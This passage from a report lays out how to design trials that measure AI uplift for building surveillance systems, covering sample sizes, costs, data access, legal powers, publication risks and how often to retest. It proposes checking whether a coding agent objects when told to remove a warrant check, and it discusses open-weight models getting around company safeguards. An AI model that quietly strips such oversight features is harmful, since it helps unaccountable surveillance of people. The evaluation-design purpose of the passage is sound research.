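The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference. For rates of 40% and 20%, p is 0.3, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so each arm needs 82 people after rounding up.

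| Completion rates to tell apart | Risk of a false alarm | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 5% | 80% | 82 |
| 40% and 20% | 5% | 95% | 134 |
| 40% and 20% | 0.5% | 80% | 139 |
| 30% and 20% | 5% | 80% | 294 |
| 10% and 5% | 5% | 80% | 435 |

Experts disagree about whether missing a real effect or raising a false alarm is the more serious error. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm risk of 0.5% for announcing a new effect. For a first surveillance trial, avoiding missed effects makes more sense as the priority, because a false alarm would probably lead to a second trial, while a missed effect might end the research.

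A trial with three skill groups, three arms and 82 people in each combination would need 738 participants. Their pay alone would cost about $1.5 million, at $50 an hour for 40 hours each. The biology trial cost $1.9 million in total, according to METR (2026), which helped run it and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Leaving out the programmers would cut the number of participants to 492, and METR's coding trials already offer some evidence about experienced developers.

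The calculation assumes that nobody in the web-search arm uses AI. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using it. If 10% of a web-search arm secretly used AI and succeeded at the AI arm's rate, the web-search arm's completion rate would rise from 20% to 22%. Detecting the smaller gap would take 103 people per arm. Researchers also need a pilot to estimate completion rates, because the biology trial, though the right size for the rates its designers expected, was far too small for the actual rates.

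### Adding data, law and police

Every participant in such a trial would receive the town's records for free, unlike most real builders. Researchers can include some of the difficulty of getting data by varying the files. Half of the participants might get full call records, and the other half only what residents post in public. The results could look like this:

| | Full call records | Public posts only |
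|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 2% |
| AI | 40% | 4% |

AI doubles the success rate in both columns, but it adds 20 percentage points for people who hold call records and only two for people who don't. Reliably detecting the difference between those gains would take about 111 people in each of the four cells.

A trial can't give participants the power to compel a phone company to cooperate or to arrest someone. To study those powers, researchers have to follow real cases and record the same facts about each one: who held the data, what law applied, how many people worked on the system, whether they could program, how long it took, and what the authorities did with the results. AI companies could supply much of this information.

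Companies would also need to publish totals, such as how many surveillance projects they found and how many had failed or stalled, to show how often people succeed. The EU code may reveal some cases, since it requires companies to report serious incidents in which a model's involvement led to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They must report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. A system used only against people in Mali would probably fall outside that rule.

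Evaluators can then combine trial results and case records to make a rough estimate. Suppose 200 provincial police offices hold call records, are free to use them, want a map of ties and have staff like the beginners in the earlier example. A gain of 35 percentage points would mean about 70 more working systems. The same gain among 100,000 hobbyists without records would add almost none. The number of such police offices has to come from the case records and from research on police forces, and it may be the hardest figure to find.

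### People who could have objected

Suppose each member of a team independently has a 5% chance of refusing the work or telling a journalist about it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 40% in a team of ten and 5% if one person works alone. Real teams offer less protection than this, because security services choose loyal staff and colleagues influence each other, but a larger team is still more likely to include someone who refuses or talks.

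A trial could measure part of this loss. Researchers would add a warrant check to the invented town's software and, midway through, tell participants to remove it, as happened in Mali. They would count how many participants and how many hired programmers object, and how often the coding agent does. An ethics board would have to approve the deception in advance, and researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the instruction was a test. The counts would show whether a model that replaces nine engineers raises any of the objections they would have raised.

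Researchers could also check whether the finished software logs searches, limits who can see the results and deletes old records. They should note whether the project left a contract or an invoice that an outsider could later request. People in the budget arm would nearly always leave one, while people in the AI arm might leave only a record of a monthly subscription fee.

### Keeping the results current

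The hacking retest shows how quickly a trial can go out of date. METR counted four leading models released during the biology trial, and proposes running trials about twice a year, with cheaper automatic tests in between. The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, about half the length of the biology trial.

In a surveillance trial, results from the web-search arm should change slowly, so researchers could reuse them for a while and recruit new people only for the AI arm. They could also have each new agent map the invented town by itself on the day it is released. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, then repeating the human trial when the prediction crosses a danger threshold. This could work for small improvements, but it would probably have missed the change from chatbots to agents, which altered what people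 could do with a model as well as the model's knowledge.

METR's schedule relies on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. They can't do this once a model's weights are public, so trials of open-weight models should come before release. Including an open-weight model in the AI arm would also show how much company safeguards help. If beginners build the map as often with it as with closed models, the closed models' refusals do little to stop a determined user.

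### What to publish, and how far to trust it

A detailed report could help the people it warns about, since a table of which agent, product or method worked best for beginners would help a police chief choose what to use. But other researchers need enough detail to check the results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold the full plans in restricted archives and review them before a trial begins. For surveillance, researchers could publish the completion rates, costs and skill thresholds, and share the instructions and logs only with people the institute has vetted.

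The software that participants build is a bigger risk than the report on the evaluation. Code that maps an invented town can map a real one with a few changes, whereas most of what a novice makes in a biology trial is harmless. So participants should work on machines they can't copy files from, and researchers should delete the software after scoring it.

The same similarity makes an invented town a better stand-in than most. A program that matches names does the same thing whether or not the people exist. But the invented data may be too tidy. If researchers generate friendships by a simple rule, an agent may discover the rule and score far better than it would on real calls. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that a safe task predicts results on similar tasks, and suggest that scores on the safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results. Researchers could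 check this by asking volunteers to share their phone logs, as 800 people did for the Stanford team, and to name their real friends. If participants who map the invented town well do no better than others on the volunteers' records, researchers should redesign the town before anyone relies on the results.
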